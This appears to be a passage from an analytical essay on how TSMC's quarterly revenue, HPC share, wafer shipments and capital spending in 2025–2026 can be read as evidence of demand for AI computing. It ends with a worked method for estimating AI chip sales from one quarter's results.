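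In October, after another analyst asked about AI growth, he said of the mid-to-high-50s forecast that "it probably will be higher" (EconoTimes, *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins*, 2026). The article also reports that TSMC's measure excludes server CPUs, so even a higher forecast using the same measure would leave out one of the fastest-growing parts of AI demand.

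The next useful figure will probably come in January 2027, if TSMC again reports accelerators' share of the previous year's revenue. Growth at the forecast rate of 57% in 2026 would bring accelerator revenue to about $35 billion, or 20% of the total. A share well above 20% would mean accelerators grew faster than forecast, while a share near 20% would mean most of HPC's growth in 2026 came from other chips.

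## What the figures can and cannot say about demand for AI computing

In October 2026 TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. The midpoint was about 6% above analysts' expectations, and 张 wrote that the forecast had renewed confidence in the worldwide boom in AI infrastructure. People usually read TSMC's results this way, taking higher revenue, and a larger HPC share of it, to mean that customers want more AI computing.

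Bank analysts reason similarly. On the January 2026 call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs compared TSMC's AI revenue growth with the growth in tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to judge whether TSMC was keeping up. Others watch TSMC's capital spending, because the company builds factories for demand it expects years later. According to a Bloomberg report cited by 张, forecasts of this spending for 2027 have become an important leading indicator for the chip industry. Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average in Bloomberg's survey was $75 billion. TSMC's budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion.

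The usual reading of these figures is fairly reliable over several years, but it can be badly wrong over a few quarters, mainly because TSMC can't make as many chips as its customers want.

### Sales and demand

Before the January 2026 call, Wei had asked cloud companies whether a lack of electricity would hold back their data centers. They said they had started working on power supply five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was chips from TSMC. In July he called the gap between demand and supply "very big". By October he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

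TSMC has not said how far demand exceeds what it can supply. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said in July that analysts were assuming demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30% to 50% above TSMC's supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give one. If the analysts' range is right, demand could fall by about a quarter to a third before TSMC's sales of these chips had to fall. As long as demand exceeds supply, those sales depend on how fast TSMC can add capacity.

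A new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected the money TSMC spent in 2026 to add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. In the meantime, TSMC is getting more wafers out of its existing factories and converting some 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production.

In many markets a shortage pushes up prices, so revenue reflects some of the unmet demand. TSMC has held back from raising prices this way. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, but said TSMC's customers could not survive price increases of four or five times. Much of the unmet demand therefore doesn't appear in TSMC's revenue, because customers are waiting for supply rather than paying much higher prices.

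### The test case of late 2025

A fall in HPC's share of revenue does not necessarily mean that AI demand is weakening. The share fell from about 60% in the first half of 2025 to 57% in the third quarter and 55% in the fourth. But in October 2025 Wei said that AI demand was stronger than TSMC had thought three months earlier, and called the numbers "insane". VectorShift's summary of the call describes TSMC's capacity for AI chips as very tight, for both wafers and packaging.

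Seasonal phone orders explain only part of the fall in HPC's share of revenue, because HPC revenue had also almost stopped growing. In US dollars, it rose about 4% in the third quarter and hardly at all in the fourth.

Even year-on-year growth would have been misleading at the end of 2025. HPC revenue grew about 57% year on year in the third quarter but only 30% in the fourth, which looks like a sharp slowdown. Growth then recovered to about 44% in the first half of 2026 and 68% in the third quarter.

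Investors seem to have made a similar mistake. TSMC's shares fell about 3% after the October 2025 results. The German technology site heise attributed the fall to the forecast of roughly flat revenue for the next quarter (*TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, 2025).

Sales of phone chips could grow while sales of AI chips did not, partly because the two used different production lines. As heise explains, Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer technology, while Apple and MediaTek were buying 3-nanometer chips. In the fourth quarter, the 3-nanometer share of wafer revenue rose from 23% to 28% and the 5-nanometer share fell from 37% to 35%, according to TSMC's *Operating Results Review*.

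Wei has an interest in sounding confident, so his word alone isn't strong evidence that demand was growing. The later rise in HPC revenue, about 18% in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the second, is better evidence. One would expect such a rise if customers had been waiting for capacity, though some of the demand may have been new, since orders for AI agents were also growing.

### Share and amount

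HPC's share can also rise because revenue from other segments falls. If HPC revenue stayed flat and smartphone revenue fell by a quarter, HPC's share would rise from 68% to about 72% with no increase in AI chip sales.

A mild version of this happened in 2026. Memory prices rose, which made phones and PCs more expensive to build, and in January Wei expected unit sales of both to grow very little. He thought TSMC would not be affected because it mostly makes chips for expensive phones, whose buyers care less about component prices. But TSMC's smartphone revenue in the third quarter was no higher in dollars than a year earlier.

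Weak phone sales account for about 2 of the 11 percentage points that HPC's share gained over that year, and growth in HPC revenue accounts for most of the rest. If smartphone revenue had grown 15%, as it did in 2025, it would have been about $1.6 billion higher, and HPC's share would have been 66%.

### Price and volume

Revenue can grow because TSMC sells more wafers or because it earns more from each one. TSMC publishes its wafer shipments, so the two are easy to separate for the company as a whole. It counts shipments in 12-inch equivalents, converting smaller wafers by area.

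| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | $90.08 billion | $122.42 billion | 35.9% |
| Wafers shipped | 12.91 million | 15.02 million | 16.4% |
| Revenue per wafer | $6,980 | $8,150 | 17% |
| Revenue per wafer, without advanced packaging | about $6,400 | about $7,300 | about 14% |

TSMC's revenue grew 35.9% in 2025 while its wafer shipments grew 16.4%, so revenue per wafer grew about 17% (1.359 ÷ 1.164 = 1.168). Slightly less than half of the revenue growth came from shipping more wafers.

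Advanced packaging raised revenue per wafer because TSMC charges for it without shipping extra wafers, and it made up a larger share of revenue than in 2024. Without packaging, revenue per wafer would have risen by about 14%.

The shift to newer nodes also contributed. TSMC charges more for a wafer at each new node, and the 3-nanometer node's share of wafer revenue rose from 18% to 24%. A 3-nanometer wafer holds more transistors than a 5-nanometer one, so the customer gets more computing for the extra money, and this part of the increase isn't ordinary inflation.

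TSMC has also raised prices for the same technology, but doesn't say by how much. Simpson, the Arete analyst who estimated that average wafer prices rose around 20%, attributed the rise to both newer nodes and price increases, at a time when TSMC was starting up more expensive factories abroad. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said that over the last few years the gains from pricing had only just covered the rising cost of equipment, materials and labor.

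Prices could affect revenue more from now on. In October 2026 Wei said they would depend on where TSMC makes a chip as well as on the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). If TSMC charges more for production in Arizona, moving an order there from Taiwan will raise revenue without adding computing. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who say TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly.

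The 16% growth in wafers probably understates how much more computing TSMC's customers got in 2025, while the 36% growth in revenue includes some plain price increases. Both figures cover every kind of chip TSMC makes, so the split between volume and price could be quite different for AI chips alone.

### Revenue and computing power

Computing power tends to grow faster than revenue because each generation of accelerators does more work. Suppose a new accelerator does 2.5 times the work of the old one and brings TSMC 50% more revenue. If TSMC sells as many of the new accelerators as it did of the old, its accelerator revenue rises 50% and their total computing power rises 150%.

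Wei gave this answer when Lu asked about tokens. He said that successive generations of Nvidia's chips had almost doubled or tripled in performance, and admitted that he had lost track of how many tokens TSMC's wafers could support. Lu's figures are hard to use because the transcript may have recorded them wrongly. It puts token growth at 15% a quarter, or about 75% a year, but it also puts AI revenue growth at 15% a year, where Lu almost certainly said 50%. If the token figure contains the same error, tokens were growing about fivefold a year.

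Performance per chip exaggerates the difference between computing and revenue, though, because chips are getting bigger. TSMC's next major node, A14, should be only 10% to 15% faster than 2-nanometer technology at the same power, so large gains have to come mostly from better designs and from putting more silicon in each package. 张 reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. Customers pay for the extra silicon, so performance per dollar improves more slowly than performance per chip.

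### What TSMC's revenue leaves out

TSMC doesn't make the memory chips in AI servers. In July, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley called memory a big chunk of AI capital spending. When memory prices rise, a cloud company spends more for the same computing, and almost none of the extra money goes to TSMC.

TSMC's figures also leave out processors that Samsung, Intel and Chinese foundries make. If a customer moved an order from TSMC to one of them, TSMC's revenue would fall with no change in demand for AI. Chan noted that several American companies were in talks with TSMC's rivals. Wei replied that preparing a chip for a new technology and bringing it to volume production takes about five years, which makes a sudden shift unlikely.

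TSMC has also sold chips that nobody is using yet. An accelerator needs a finished building, electricity, cooling and a rack before it can be used. TSMC's accounts do not directly show such delays, because its inventory figures cover only its own stock. That stock rose to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 82 in the third, but TSMC attributed the rise to the start of 2-nanometer production.

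TSMC tries to find out about delays in other ways. Wei said in July that the company was checking the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that its chips would not end up in storage. In October he said TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers, and that the results so far were good.

### Whether the orders will last

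Site visits can show that a data center is ready for its chips, but not that it will earn back its cost. People who talk of an AI bubble worry that data centers won't. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan raised the subject in January 2026, and Wei said he was "also very nervous", because investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

Wei had spent three or four months asking cloud companies whether the demand was real. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow, and one said AI was bringing more customers to its social media services. He also looked at their finances and found the companies "very rich".

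This is only somewhat reassuring. The cloud companies were asking TSMC for more capacity at the time, so they had a strong incentive to sound confident, and Wei didn't publish the evidence they showed him. They are rich enough to pay for what they order, but they could still build too much and then stop ordering for a year or two.

Wei doesn't take customers' forecasts at face value. In July he said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that their truths combined were "not a truth", because chief executives have to be aggressive. If three chip designers each honestly expect to win half of a market, their forecasts add up to one and a half times its size.

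TSMC therefore plans for less than the total its customers ask for, using a judgment that Wei admitted "might not be correct". This limits what analysts can learn from its capital spending. A higher budget means TSMC expects more demand, but it bases that expectation largely on what the same customers tell it. Rising equipment prices also push the budget up, and Wei named them as the second reason for the increase in July.

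If demand has been overestimated, revenue would probably be late to show it, as it was during the chip surplus of 2022. There is now also a backlog of unfilled orders, which would have to shrink before sales fell. Wei expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

### How to read a quarter's results

The steps below turn a quarter's HPC share into a rough estimate of AI demand, with the third quarter of 2026 as the example.

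1. **Convert HPC revenue to US dollars and compare it with the same quarter a year earlier.** HPC had 68% of $46.72 billion, or $31.8 billion. A year earlier it had 57% of $33.10 billion, the total that TSMC (2025) reported, or $18.9 billion. The increase is about 68%, while HPC's share rose by only 11 points.

2. **Estimate the AI part.** On the broad definition, which includes networking chips and CPUs for AI data centers, AI made up about 46% to 60% of HPC revenue in 2025. That gives $8.7 billion to $11.3 billion for the third quarter of that year. If the rest of HPC has since grown by between nothing and 15%, AI brought in $20 billion to $24 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 to 2.5 times as much as a year earlier.

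3. **Adjust for price.** If revenue per wafer rose 17% again, the increase in volume was about 1.7 to 2.1 times. The quarter's own shipments, from TSMC's management report, give a better figure than 17%. The adjustment removes too much in one respect, because some of the extra revenue per wafer pays for better technology.

4. **Compare the result with advanced packaging.** Packaging capacity limits how many accelerators TSMC's customers can sell. In January TSMC forecast that packaging would bring in a low-teens percentage of 2026 revenue. At 11% to 13% of about $176 billion, that would be $19 billion to $23 billion, roughly 55% to 85% more than in 2025. AI revenue seems to have grown faster than this, so networking chips and CPUs may have grown faster than accelerators. Customers may also be getting more packaging done elsewhere, which Wei said he would welcome because TSMC's own shortage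 was limiting their growth.

5. **Compare it with Nvidia's data-center revenue and cloud companies' capital spending.** Growth rates are more useful here than amounts, because Nvidia's revenue includes its profit margin and cloud spending includes land and buildings. Nvidia sells its chips some time after TSMC bills for the wafers, so its next two quarters matter most. If its data-center revenue grows much more slowly than TSMC's AI revenue while its inventory climbs, chips are probably piling up. Slower growth without the inventory may only mean that custom accelerators are gaining ground. A fall in cloud companies' spending plans would be a more serious warning, even if TSMC's revenue were still rising, because TSMC could go on filling old orders for several quarters.

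The first four steps suggest that TSMC's sales of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 were roughly double those of a year earlier, and that higher prices explain only a small part of the increase. Demand exceeded sales by an amount that TSMC won't disclose.
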